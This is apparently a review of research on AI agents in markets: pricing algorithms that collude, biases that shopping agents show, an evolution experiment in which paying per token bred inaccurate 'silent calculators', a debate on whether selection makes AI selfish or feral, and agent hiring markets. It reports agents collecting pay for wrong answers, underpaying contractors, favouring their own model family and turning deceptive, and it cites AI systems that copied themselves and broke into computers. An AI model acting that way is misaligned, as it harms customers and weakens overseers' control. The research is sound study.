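Prices fell under both rules, but buyers gained reliably only under the second. The table compares each rule with no rule, and shows the dynamic rule at its most effective setting, in which 96% or 99% of shoppers saw one seller and the rest saw both. Consumer surplus is what buyers gain from their purchases beyond the price they pay, including the benefit of variety.

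| Rule | Products | Price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show only the cheapest seller | Distinct | −7% | −7% |
| Show only the cheapest seller | Similar | −8% | +35% |
| Dynamic rule | Distinct | −18% | +25% |
| Dynamic rule | Similar | −15% | +75% |

For distinct products, the dynamic rule lowered the price to about $1.38, below the competitive price without any rule. For similar products, it lowered the price only to about $1.48, still far above the competitive price of $1.10. The gain in consumer surplus for similar products was large partly because buyers had been getting so little before.

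These results depend on how the programs learn, so Johnson and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation rate, with 70% of shoppers seeing one seller. The table shows how often buyers gained.

| Sellers and products | Show only the cheapest | Dynamic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two sellers, distinct products | 13% | 68% |
| Two sellers, similar products | 83% | 80% |
| Three sellers, distinct products | 0% | 98% |

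The simple rule did better when sellers were less patient, so it is least useful where collusion is most likely. At δ = 0.85, it helped buyers of distinct products once at least 73% of shoppers saw only one seller.

The dynamic rule had problems that the theory did not predict. When every shopper saw only one seller, prices rose sharply again. The hidden seller earned nothing at almost any price it tried, so its program couldn't learn that a deeper cut would have worked. A very large margin caused a similar problem. Results improved when the programs could record which seller held the display slot, and consumer surplus rose by up to 50% for distinct products. A platform that uses such a rule therefore has good reason to announce it, so that sellers can build programs that account for it.

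The same sellers stayed in the simulation throughout, so all these changes came from sellers adapting. In a real shop, the dynamic rule could also affect which sellers survive. A new seller facing an incumbent at $1.38 would have to charge less than $1.08 to be seen, even if it could profitably sell at $1.20. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding low prices alone could also favor sellers of cheap, poor-quality goods.

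*Supplement to "Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms"* (2023) analyses one remedy for the incumbent's advantage, in which the platform occasionally ignores the advantage and gives the slot to the cheapest seller. It proves that prices still fall to cost if such resets are rare enough and the margin is large enough. The proof covers showing several sellers at once only when there are many more sellers than slots. With the demand for distinct products above, two slots would require almost 6,000 sellers. Fewer might be enough in practice, since the proof shows that this many are sufficient, but not that they are necessary.

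The published version of the main study (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) also concludes that a platform may need rules that depend on past behaviour and treat sellers unequally. Such rules stop the programs from taking turns and splitting the profit.

### Would the platform choose the better rule?

A platform that charges a fixed fee per item gains when buyers buy more, but one that takes a percentage of the price can lose when prices fall. The table applies the simulation's demand for distinct products to 100 shoppers. It assumes both sellers are visible without the rule and only one with it. The fee levels are illustrative.

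| | No rule, $1.68 | Dynamic rule, $1.38 |
|---|---|---|
| Items sold | 88 | 92 |
| Total sales | $147 | $127 |
| Income from a 15% commission | $22.12 | $19.10 |
| Income from a fee of 20 cents per item | $17.56 | $18.45 |

With the 15% commission, the platform needs about 16% more shoppers to make up for the lower price. Lower prices may attract them, but an individual seller has little reason to cut its price to bring shoppers to the whole platform. Johnson and colleagues calculated how much the number of shoppers would have to grow to keep total sales constant when 70% of them saw one seller. For distinct products under the dynamic rule, it would have to grow by 2% for every 1% rise in consumer surplus. For similar products, 0.3% would be enough.

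The effect on the platform also depends on sellers' costs. According to the supplement, if costs are close to zero, both rules reduce a commission-only platform's income, because competition can push the price to almost nothing. If costs are high enough, prices without a rule may be so high that lowering them increases total sales, benefiting both the platform and its buyers. A platform acting in its own interest will therefore choose the better rule in some markets but not in others.

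Regulators can change the display rule instead, but this can hurt buyers in some ways even when it increases price competition. MSI's *Does Regulating Platform Recommendation Algorithms Help Sellers and Buyers?* summarises research on a British rule that stopped Amazon's recommendation algorithm from favouring its own offers. Price competition increased, mainly in niche markets with lower-rated products, while variety, purchases and average ratings fell. The rule did not reward price cuts, so these findings don't test Johnson and colleagues' proposals.

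### Which products AI buyers choose

Some shops ban AI shopping agents, but in shops that allow them, the display has to persuade a language model instead of a person. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop to measure how three 2025 models choose products. Each model saw eight products in two rows of four and picked one for a typical shopper. They randomised the products' positions and badges and varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews to estimate each feature's effect separately.

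In the study's statistical model, each feature multiplies the odds that the AI buyer picks a product. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop multiplies the odds by about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance of being picked has odds of 1 to 9, so the badge raises them to 2.9 to 9, or a chance of about 24%. The table shows what happens to a product that starts at 10%, with the first row calculated from the study's estimates.

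| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Gains an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Gains a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Average rating rises by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 as the buyer, a seller that moved to the top row could roughly double its price and still sell as often. GPT-4.1 favored the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. Sponsored products sold less often than identical unsponsored products in the same position, but paying for a better position could still be worthwhile.

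The models also favored certain positions when they received the products as a plain text list, so the page layout did not cause the position bias. Telling them to ignore position made little difference. An update could change the bias, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash went from favoring the bottom row in its preview version to favoring the top row in its official release. For a seller, such an update has the same effect as a new ranking rule, but the shop did not make the change and may not know about it.

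The models also missed small differences. When one product was slightly cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 chose a more expensive one about 9% of the time. When one product's rating was 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a different one 28.7% of the time. The models made fewer errors when the differences were larger. But pricing programs often compete through small price cuts, and sellers have less reason to make these cuts if AI buyers overlook some of them.

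Sellers can adapt to an AI buyer by changing their text. Allouah and colleagues gave an AI seller one product's details and its rivals' sales, and asked it to rewrite the product's description without inventing features. They ran the same 200 trials with the old and new descriptions. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but a few had very large ones, including one that raised an iPhone cover's share with Gemini 2.5 Flash by 23.6 points.

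A seller that gains 23.6 points without improving its product or lowering its price has taken those sales from rivals. The experiment changed only one seller's text at a time, so it doesn't show what would happen if all eight sellers rewrote theirs. Their gains could partly cancel out, while any seller that didn't rewrite its text would lose sales.

### Accepting the first offer

AI buyers that negotiate can have a stronger bias, which favors whichever seller replies first. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft. AI agents acting for customers searched for restaurants or building contractors, asked the businesses' AI agents about prices and services, and paid for one of the offers they received. All the models tested, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, favored the first offer, which gave fast replies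 a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

The study measures a customer's gain as

gain = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a customer wants a meal worth $40 to them at a restaurant with parking. A restaurant without parking offers the meal for $24 after one second, and one with parking offers it for $18 after five. The second offer gives the customer a gain of $22, and the first gives them a loss of $24. If the AI buyer takes the first offer, the four-second lead costs the customer $46, and the better restaurant loses the sale.

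Under this kind of selection, restaurants would gain more by investing in faster replies than in better food, much as trading firms invest in faster connections. A marketplace could adapt the batch auctions that Budish and colleagues proposed for exchanges. It would collect offers for a few seconds and deliver them together in random order, so a fast reply would no longer guarantee first place.

The AI buyers made worse decisions when they had more choice. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on the list. Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists led the agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and accept their offers because they arrived early. When the search returned only the three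 best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. A marketplace can therefore use good search to limit the harm from the bias toward early offers, without changing the AI buyer.

### When the platform and its sellers exploit the same buyer

A platform can also use an AI buyer's habits for its own profit. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated one platform, six sellers of different quality and one AI buyer. The buyer was a formula and not a language model:

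score = weight on quality × quality − weight on price × price + bias

The bias term raised the score of products that had a good position, a badge or a persuasive description. Affonso based its size on measurements of models from 2025 and earlier, including measurements by Allouah and colleagues. The platform chose how much weight to give quality and how much to give sellers' payments for prominence when ranking products. The sellers chose how much to pay and how heavily to manipulate their descriptions. Both used Q-learning, without communicating with each other.

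| Who learned | Consumer surplus | Change from a fair market |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (ranking by quality, no manipulation) | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

If the two effects had only added up, buyers would have lost 17.4%. They lost more than twice as much because the platform sold the positions that the AI buyer favored, and persuasive descriptions worked best in those positions. Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion. Unlike the sellers in Johnson and colleagues' simulation, the platform and its sellers don't have to punish each other to sustain the collusion, because each profits from the buyer's bias whatever the other does.

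Paid ranking also changed which sellers succeeded. The lowest-quality of the six sellers made 5.5% of sales when the platform ranked by quality and 18.6% when it gave weight to payments. The second figure is higher than the 16.7% expected from picking sellers at random.

In this simulation, buyers gained when only the sellers learned, because the better sellers had higher profit margins and could afford more persuasive descriptions. Those descriptions drew the AI buyer to better products. In a market where poor products have the highest margins, the same tactics could draw it to worse ones.

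Affonso also held the platform's ranking formula fixed and let the sellers learn. Their learning raised consumer surplus by 7–9% when payments had no more than 67% of the weight in the formula, but reduced it by 69% when payments had all the weight. Affonso describes this as a switch between helpful and harmful manipulation, but tested no weights between 67% and 100%, so the change could be more gradual.

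Most of the harm came from position bias. A buyer with only that bias lost 29.4%, while one susceptible only to manipulated descriptions gained 10.3%. The developer of an AI buyer could therefore remove much of the platform's power by shuffling the products before the model sees them. The model would still favor some positions, but sellers could not pay to be in them.

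## Paying for accuracy or for brevity: a market of evolving language models

The pricing programs in a simulated shop could see their profits and learn from them. On a real platform, agents usually adapt in this way while selection is also happening, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Pilgrim and colleagues built a market in which agents can't adapt, because they never learn how the market pays or whether their last answer was right, and they don't remember earlier rounds. Any change in the population must therefore come from which agents survive and get copied, or from what happens to their instructions during copying.

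### How the market works

Each of the 20 agents runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from the company Anthropic. The agents differ only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. The founders' prompts were all variations on a short text that described an assistant for answering arithmetic questions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as

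(60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936)

The answer is 3,267,187,334, which is hard to produce in one go. The researchers had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so an agent could calculate step by step only by writing the steps in its reply. Writing them out uses tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model produces.

Agents in the two paying markets started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. The markets charged for different things.

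| | Accuracy rule | Token rule | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 500 for a wrong answer | 1 per output token | None, and no payments |
| Who leaves | Agents with a balance below zero | Agents with a balance below zero | Two agents a round, at random |
| Who gets copied | One of the five most profitable survivors | One of the five most profitable survivors | Any agent, at random |

To make a copy, the researchers had the same model rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation". They told it nothing about the market either, so it could not aim for a more profitable prompt. They ran each of the three versions ten times, using the same ten sets of problems for every version.

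### Who goes bankrupt

If an agent answers a fraction a of the problems correctly and uses t tokens per answer, its average profit per round is

accuracy rule: 100 − 500 × (1 − a)

token rule: 100 − t

Under the accuracy rule, an agent's balance rises by 100 after a right answer and falls by 400 after a wrong one, so it breaks even at 80% accuracy. The average agent in the first round got only 37% right, so its expected loss was 215 a round. A new agent goes bankrupt if its first three answers are wrong. The chance of this is about a quarter for an agent with 37% accuracy and about 1 in 4,600 for one with 94%.

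Under the token rule, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens. The average first-round agent used 309 and lost 209. At that rate, its balance would fall from 1,000 to 164 after four rounds and below zero in the fifth. The table shows both formulas applied to the average agent at the start and end of each market.

| Average agent | Profit under the accuracy rule | Profit under the token rule |
|---|---|---|
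| First round (37% correct, 309 tokens) | −215 | −209 |
| Last round, accuracy rule (94% correct, 443 tokens) | +70 | −343 |
| Last round, token rule (10% correct, 160 tokens) | −350 | −60 |

The agents left in each market at the end would soon go bankrupt in the other. After 25 rounds, the average agent under the token rule was still losing money, so selection for shorter answers was still under way.

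### What evolved

| Market | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rule | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token rule | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Every run under the accuracy rule ended with accuracy and token use at least as high as in every run under the token rule. The control populations also became more accurate and wordier, though ten runs were too few to rule out chance. Compared with the control, the accuracy rule raised accuracy, and the token rule lowered both accuracy and token use. The difference in token use between the accuracy rule and the control (443 against 383) could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that paying for accuracy selected for longer answers.

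The agents inherit ordinary text, so anyone can read what evolved. Prompts from the last rounds under the accuracy rule contained instructions such as "Double-check your calculations" and "Accuracy always takes precedence over speed". Under the token rule they included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". The rewriting model produced all sorts of prompts, with nothing steering it toward silence, but the agents with terse prompts lasted longer and had more copies.

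In eight of the ten token runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control. On average, 1.3 founding lines survived under the token rule, 5.1 under the accuracy rule and 6.7 in the control. The token market and the control both replaced about two agents a round, so turnover does not explain the greater loss of lines under the token rule. The accuracy market replaced only 0.74 agents a round, so chance alone would have removed fewer lines there than in the control. Comparing the two therefore understates how strongly the accuracy rule selected among founders.

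### Why accuracy fell when nobody had priced it

The token rule ignored accuracy, yet accuracy fell by 27 percentage points. Biologists explain such changes with the Price equation, which compares the average value of a trait in two groups, usually parents and their offspring. *Price's equation made clear* notes that the groups need not be biological. In its simplest form, which assumes exact copies, the equation is

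change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with fitness / average fitness

Fitness is the number of copies an agent has in the next round, counting the agent itself if it survives. The covariance between the trait and fitness is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is negative when agents with more of the trait tend to leave fewer copies.

Suppose a market that charges for tokens has four agents.

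| Agent | Tokens per answer | Accuracy | Copies in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10% | 2 |
| B | 300 | 50% | 1 |
| C | 300 | 60% | 1 |
| D | 500 | 80% | 0 |

Average accuracy is 50% and average fitness is 1. The average of accuracy times fitness is (0.10 × 2 + 0.50 + 0.60 + 0) / 4 = 0.325, so the covariance is 0.325 − 0.50 = −0.175. Average accuracy therefore falls by 17.5 percentage points in one round, to 32.5%, while average token use falls from 300 to 200. D left because it used too many tokens, so its accuracy no longer counts toward the average.

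The size of the side effect depends on how closely the two traits are linked. If each extra token lowers fitness by a constant amount b, and accuracy has no separate effect on fitness, then

covariance of fitness with tokens = −b × variance of tokens

covariance of fitness with accuracy = −b × covariance of tokens with accuracy

Dividing the second line by the first removes b. With both changes measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, the result is

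change in accuracy = r × change in tokens

where r is the correlation between the two traits. Pilgrim and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.82 across the 1,751 agents in their experiment. In one round of selection with exact copies, a rule that lowers average token use by one standard deviation would therefore lower average accuracy by 0.82 standard deviations. With a correlation of zero, accuracy would have stayed where it was.

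Copies in the experiment were not exact, so the full equation needs another term. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* gives it as

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

where w is an agent's fitness, w̄ the average fitness, z the trait and Δz̄ the change in its average. The last term is the average difference between copies and their parents, with parents that leave more copies counting for more. The control isolates this term, because random removal gives no trait a systematic advantage. Its rise from 38% to 67% suggests that the rewriting model tended to add detail, which made agents more accurate without any selection.

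If that tendency is real, selection under the token rule had to overcome it to bring accuracy down to 10%. It may also have helped raise accuracy under the accuracy rule. The control's 29-point rise is about half of the accuracy market's 57-point rise, but the accuracy market made far fewer copies, so rewriting probably contributed less there.

The link between tokens and accuracy comes from the model, not from either payment rule, since the correlation was 0.78 even in the control. An operator could therefore measure such a link before setting a price by running agents with varied prompts and recording how their traits vary together. Canada's message fee reduced cancellations and had a similar side effect, wider spreads, but nobody had measured the link in advance.

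Pilgrim and colleagues chose a link that researchers already knew about, but other links are harder to foresee. As examples, they cite work in which training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in unrelated situations, and work in which training for human approval made models more flattering and less accurate.

### What the experiment leaves out

The experiment used one model and one kind of arithmetic problem. After a pilot, the researchers adjusted the population size, the number of rounds and the rewriting instruction, and they say the result shows that such evolution can happen, not how common it is. Other models might evolve differently. In an earlier study by Vallinder and Hughes, which the researchers cite, agents played a game about giving to others, and new agents received advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose unreliably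 with Gemini 1.5 and fell with GPT-4o. That study had no neutral control, so these changes could also have come from the way new agents wrote their strategies.

The agents never traded or communicated with one another, which rules out collusion as an explanation but also leaves out much of what happens in a real market. A later section describes agents that bid against each other for contracts and become deceptive.

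No version of the market charged for both errors and tokens, as a real customer might. The final averages give a rough idea of what such a rule would do. If a wrong answer still costs 500 and each token costs c, the two evolved types earn

accurate type: 70 − 443c

brief type: −350 − 160c

The accurate type does better than the brief type whenever the token price c is below about 1.5, but it makes a profit only when c is below about 0.16. At a price of 0.1, the accurate type earns about 26 a round and the brief type loses 366. At the experiment's price of 1, both go bankrupt, and a population could survive only if it found a cheaper way to be accurate. A moderate token price therefore need not eliminate accuracy if errors cost enough.

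Checking every answer can be expensive, so a customer might check one in ten and charge the fine only when it finds an error. With tokens priced at 0.1, the accurate type then still earns more, about 53 a round compared with 39 for the brief type. But the brief type now makes a profit and would seldom go bankrupt. Agents in this market are copied only when others leave, so selection for accuracy would be slow.

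Pilgrim and colleagues expect pressure towards short answers to be common, because in most AI systems tokens cost money or are limited. They accept that agents giving wrong answers are unlikely to succeed where customers check the work. The collapse in accuracy matters most for tasks that customers cannot or do not check.

### The warning about selfish AI

The experiment bears on a dispute that had been largely theoretical. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will produce AI systems that act against human interests, even if no developer wants this. He relies on three conditions for natural selection formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin:

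1. Individuals differ.
2. Later versions resemble earlier ones.
3. Some variants spread faster than others.

AI agents can meet all three if companies copy and modify successful systems. Hendrycks gives the example of two agents, one told never to break the law and the other told not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and companies will copy it. He expects this selection to favor deception and pursuing power. He calls such behavior selfish if it helps an agent spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it.

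By that definition, the silent calculators were selfish, because they spread by collecting payment for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues point out the resemblance, and their design shows that the behaviour needs no intention, since no agent knew that short answers were profitable.

### Breeding and running wild

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Dogs meet them too, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by not breeding aggressive ones. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts from this broad definition of natural selection but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which no one chooses the survivors.

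Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. Today's AI systems are domesticated in this sense, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. Competition between companies doesn't change this, and it can improve safety when customers and regulators punish accidents, as happened in aviation. But Boudry and Friederich think domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since an army could breed one to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that feral AI systems, copying themselves and competing without supervision, could be a grave danger.

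Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, draw nearly the same distinction, between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios, but think that AI is moving towards the second. They also doubt that breeding is safe in the meantime, because selecting for one trait can change others correlated with it. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers have bred animals for traits, such as milk yield, that don't affect people's ability to control them. Developers, however, breed AI systems for cognitive ability, which may make the systems better at deceiving people and avoiding control.

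Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that ability and the urge to escape don't have to come together. Programmers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs are as easy to control as ever. He also argues that domestication doesn't require a single breeder, so it can continue even when users, hobbyists and criminals all copy and modify openly available models. Thousands of people with different aims domesticated medieval dogs and crops. If a company selects an AI system for its power to hold people's attention, the harm comes from the company's aims, not from blind evolution.

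Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered a shorter version of Boudry's argument in *Reply to Boudry*, in July 2026. They argue that human-controlled breeding can still go wrong, because developers can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour, and tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Making a system more useful can also make it harder to control. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. These abilities did not evolve, but they could allow a move from human-controlled breeding to an ecosystem. Given the stakes, Müller and colleagues want regulation before the danger is certain.

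In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that developers see only outward behaviour, but notes that the same was true of nearly all breeding before modern genetics. He objects to a general rule of precaution because it can fail to account for what is lost by giving up a technology, as he thinks happened with nuclear power. He also denies that current language models deceive in the biological sense, because a model's future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone.

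Both sides agree on the most concrete policy, keeping self-replicating agents from operating uncontrolled. They disagree about how close that danger is, which is hard to settle without a way to measure it. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until it is turned into measurable thresholds.

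### What the silent calculators add to the dispute

By Boudry and Friederich's criterion, the agents in the experiment were fully domesticated, because the researchers' program did all the copying and removing and no agent could reproduce by itself. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that AI systems are about to go feral. Only the prompts evolved, while the model itself stayed the same.

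But the experiment does show that complete control over reproduction is not enough to get a useful agent. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expected that a system that didn't do what people want "would be severely unfit and soon die out". This was true under the accuracy rule, but under the token rule the systems that did what a customer would want died out first, because the market didn't measure whether answers were correct.

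Boudry can accept this result, since he and Friederich acknowledge that breeding can go wrong. They mention potato varieties that became poisonous because breeders did not understand the genes they were selecting. He could also say that "selfish" adds nothing to the explanation, because the payment rule already explains the silence. But his distinction between domestic and feral does little to help a platform's operator predict how a particular price will affect agents already under control.

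The experiment confirms the mechanism Müller and colleagues describe, but not the danger they warn of. Their warning depends on a correlation between ability and resistance to control, but Pilgrim and colleagues measured one between accuracy and length. The token rule also made agents worse at their task, whereas the warning concerns agents that become more capable. Boudry's chess programs suggest that ability can grow without resistance, but a chess program can't act outside its game. Researchers could use the same method to test directly whether ability and resistance are correlated, by varying the prompts of capable agents in a sandbox and measuring whether the agents that complete more tasks also obey fewer instructions to stop.

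## Markets where AI agents hire one another

The agents that evolved into silent calculators received no feedback, so only copying and removal could change the population. On a real platform, agents would also see what the rules reward and adjust their behavior. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a market where both processes operate. Its 25 agents hire one another, and the market regularly replaces the poorest agent with a copy of the richest.

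### How the agents trade

The agents run on five inexpensive models, including GPT 5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model family has five agents with different skills, such as coding or data science. In every round:

1. Each agent receives tasks from a simulated owner and posts them, since it may not do its own tasks.
2. Other agents send sealed bids, each with a price and a plan.
3. The poster chooses a contractor by price, plan and reputation.
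4. The contractor does the work and pays for the computing.
5. The poster inspects the work and pays between 50% and 100% of the bid.
6. The poster collects the task's reward from its owner, and the market records what the poster paid.

One contract covers ten similar jobs. Its reward is

reward = 10 × 5 × reference cost / success rate

where the reference cost is what a standard model spends on one job, and a low success rate marks a hard task. If the reference cost is two cents and the success rate 50%, the reward is $2.00. Suppose the contractor bids $1.20 and spends $0.70.

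| Poster's payment | Poster gains | Contractor gains |
|---|---|---|
| Full bid, $1.20 | $0.80 | $0.50 |
| Minimum, $0.60 | $1.40 | −$0.10 |

The total gain is $1.30 either way, so a market like this can create a lot of value while some agents cheat others out of their share.

Liu and colleagues found that agents produced 1.58 times as much surplus per completed task when they could hire one another as when they did their own tasks. Surplus is the quality-adjusted value of the work minus the computing cost. One likely reason for the increase is that an agent that lacked the skill for its task could hire one that had it. Wealth was also more equal in the market. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents have the same wealth and 1 when one agent has everything, was 0.33 in the market and 0.42 among agents working alone.

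But posters paid less than 95% of the bid for 14% of the work that met an adequate standard. Some of this underpayment may have been error. Posters recognised excellent work and complete failures, but for work of low but not zero quality, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16.

### Do fair payers get rich?

Agents that paid a larger share of their bids as posters tended to end up richer (correlation 0.438). Liu and colleagues conclude that the market eventually marginalizes agents that pay unfairly. Reputation could explain this, because contractors see a poster's record before they bid and can avoid posters that underpay.

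The correlation is not strong enough evidence for that conclusion. Its square is 0.19, so payment records account for about a fifth of the variation in final wealth. A capable model might both judge work accurately and earn more as a contractor, in which case fair payment would not be the cause of its wealth. Richer agents may also find it easier to pay in full. Researchers could separate these explanations by setting some agents' payment shares at random and comparing their wealth.

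The market also removed too few agents for selection to do much. With one replacement every six rounds, a 24-round run replaces at most four of the 25 agents. Suppose the four that left had paid 80% of their bids on average and the copies paid 95%. The market-wide average would rise by only

4 × 15 / 25 = 2.4 percentage points

Any larger change within a run would have to come mostly from agents changing their behaviour, which they did in other respects. Some model families came to work mainly as posters and others mainly as contractors, and pairs of agents hired each other far more often than chance would predict.

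### Showing identities and replacing agents faster

Liu and colleagues then changed one condition at a time. Telling agents which model family they were dealing with had the largest effect. Trade between families fell sharply, while quality and wealth did not improve. Each agent had 24 possible partners, 20 of them from other families, so about 83% of trades would be between families if agents chose partners at random.

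Agents here used disclosed model identities to favor their own model family, although a platform might disclose identities to make agents accountable. This favoritism could affect which agents survive, because a new model with no others from its family in the market would find few customers, however good its work. Diagon may understate the damage, since every family had one specialist in each skill, so most posters could favor their own family and still find the skill they needed.

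Replacing agents six times as fast (three every three rounds instead of one every six) lowered both quality and wealth. Up to 24 agents left during a run, almost as many as the market held. The first three left after three rounds, when a low balance may reflect bad luck more than poor work. Copies also inherit their parent's skill, so rapid copying can fill the market with one kind of specialist and eliminate another. Liu and colleagues call this a compound stress test, and it can't show which of these effects caused the decline.

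The size of these effects is hard to judge because the study reports them as standardised differences, meaning the change in an average divided by its usual variation. Average balances varied by only about 6% between ordinary runs, so a 6% fall would count as one standard deviation. Researchers normally call an effect of that size large, although a platform's users might barely notice it.

Instructing agents to be honest or collaborative did not reliably reduce payment disputes. This makes sense if many disputes come from misjudged work, since an honest poster that mistakes adequate work for bad work will still underpay. Diagon can also let a third party decide the payment, which addresses this problem more directly, but Liu and colleagues did not test that rule.

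### Open prices and pay for quality

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) tests two other rules on a simulated freelance platform. In each of 100 rounds, an agent either bids for jobs or gives up that round's income to train in one skill. A round of training closes a tenth of the gap between the agent's skill and the maximum of 1, so a skill of 0.40 rises to 0.46.

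A formula stands in for the clients. In the standard version, it ranks bidders by

score = reputation^0.6 × (budget / bid)^0.4

An agent with a reputation of 0.5 has to bid about 24% less than one with a reputation of 0.6 to get the same score. Small random variations in the rankings represent differences between clients.

The first experiment compared sealed bids with open pricing, in which agents see the previous round's winning prices. The second compared a flat fee with pay in proportion to quality. Chiu and colleagues repeated both in ten versions of the market that used different formulas for ranking, reputation and training. The figures below are averages across all versions. Those for bids and training cover the last ten rounds, and those for client utility cover the whole run.

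| Rule change | Measure | Before | After | Versions showing the expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed to open prices | Winning bid, as a share of the budget | 71% | 61% | 10 of 10 |
| Sealed to open prices | Rounds spent training | 19.7% | 18.0% | 5 of 10 |
| Flat fee to pay for quality | Client utility | 0.31 | 0.66 | 10 of 10 |
| Flat fee to pay for quality | Rounds spent training | 19.7% | 21.1% | 4 of 10 |

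Open prices made agents undercut one another. On a job with a budget of $8, the average winning bid fell from $5.68 to $4.88. According to the study, this price competition also discourages training, but the evidence is weak. Training fell in five versions, stayed the same in two and rose in three, including the standard version, where it went from 14.4% to 21.4% of rounds.

Paying agents in proportion to the quality of their work more than doubled client utility, and more training can't be the main reason. In one version, agents trained in 19.2% of rounds over the whole run, down from 25.0%, yet utility still rose from 0.30 to 0.67. Agents may instead have chosen jobs that suited them. Suppose an agent delivers 80% of full quality in coding and 40% in writing, and could charge $5 for a coding job or $7 for a writing job. It earns more from writing under a flat fee, but when pay is proportional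 to quality, it earns $4.00 from coding and $2.80 from writing. Clients also pay less for poor work under this rule, which would raise their utility even if agents did nothing differently.

The simulated platform has access to the exact quality of every job. Posters in Diagon had to judge quality themselves and often got it wrong, so a real platform that paid for quality would probably gain less than the simulated one and have more disputes.

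Markets tend to concentrate when agents can take several jobs at once, because the agents with the best reputations can accept nearly every job. In a test with agents that acted at random, the platform kept a separate reputation for each type of job, so different agents could lead in different fields. The Gini coefficient was 0.70 with one type and 0.24 with 64. With 64 language-model agents, going from four types to 16 lowered it less, from 0.66 to 0.57.

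These experiments fixed the number of agents of each kind, but their shares of earnings varied. In a comparison of eight language models and two simple programs, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B earned the largest share, 15%, with bids that averaged 55% of the budget, while Llama 4 Maverick earned under 4%. If the platform had copied high earners and removed low earners, it might have selected for aggressive underbidding. But underbidding was not the only successful strategy, since GPT-5 bid much higher and came within a percentage point of GPT-OSS-120B's share.

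### Services that the customer cannot judge

A car owner often can't tell whether a mechanic did the right repair. Economists call this kind of service a credence good. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) tested several rules for such a market with AI agents as the four experts and four customers, all running on GPT-5.1.

Each customer has a small or a large problem with equal probability, and only the expert knows which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems. An expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

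With no rules, a selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher of its two prices. This solves half the problems, so customers expect a benefit of 5 before paying. Under a liability rule, experts have to solve every problem, which costs them 4 on average. If competition pushes the price down to 5, an expert earns 1 and a customer gains 10 − 5 = 5. In theory, the rule doubles the market's total income.

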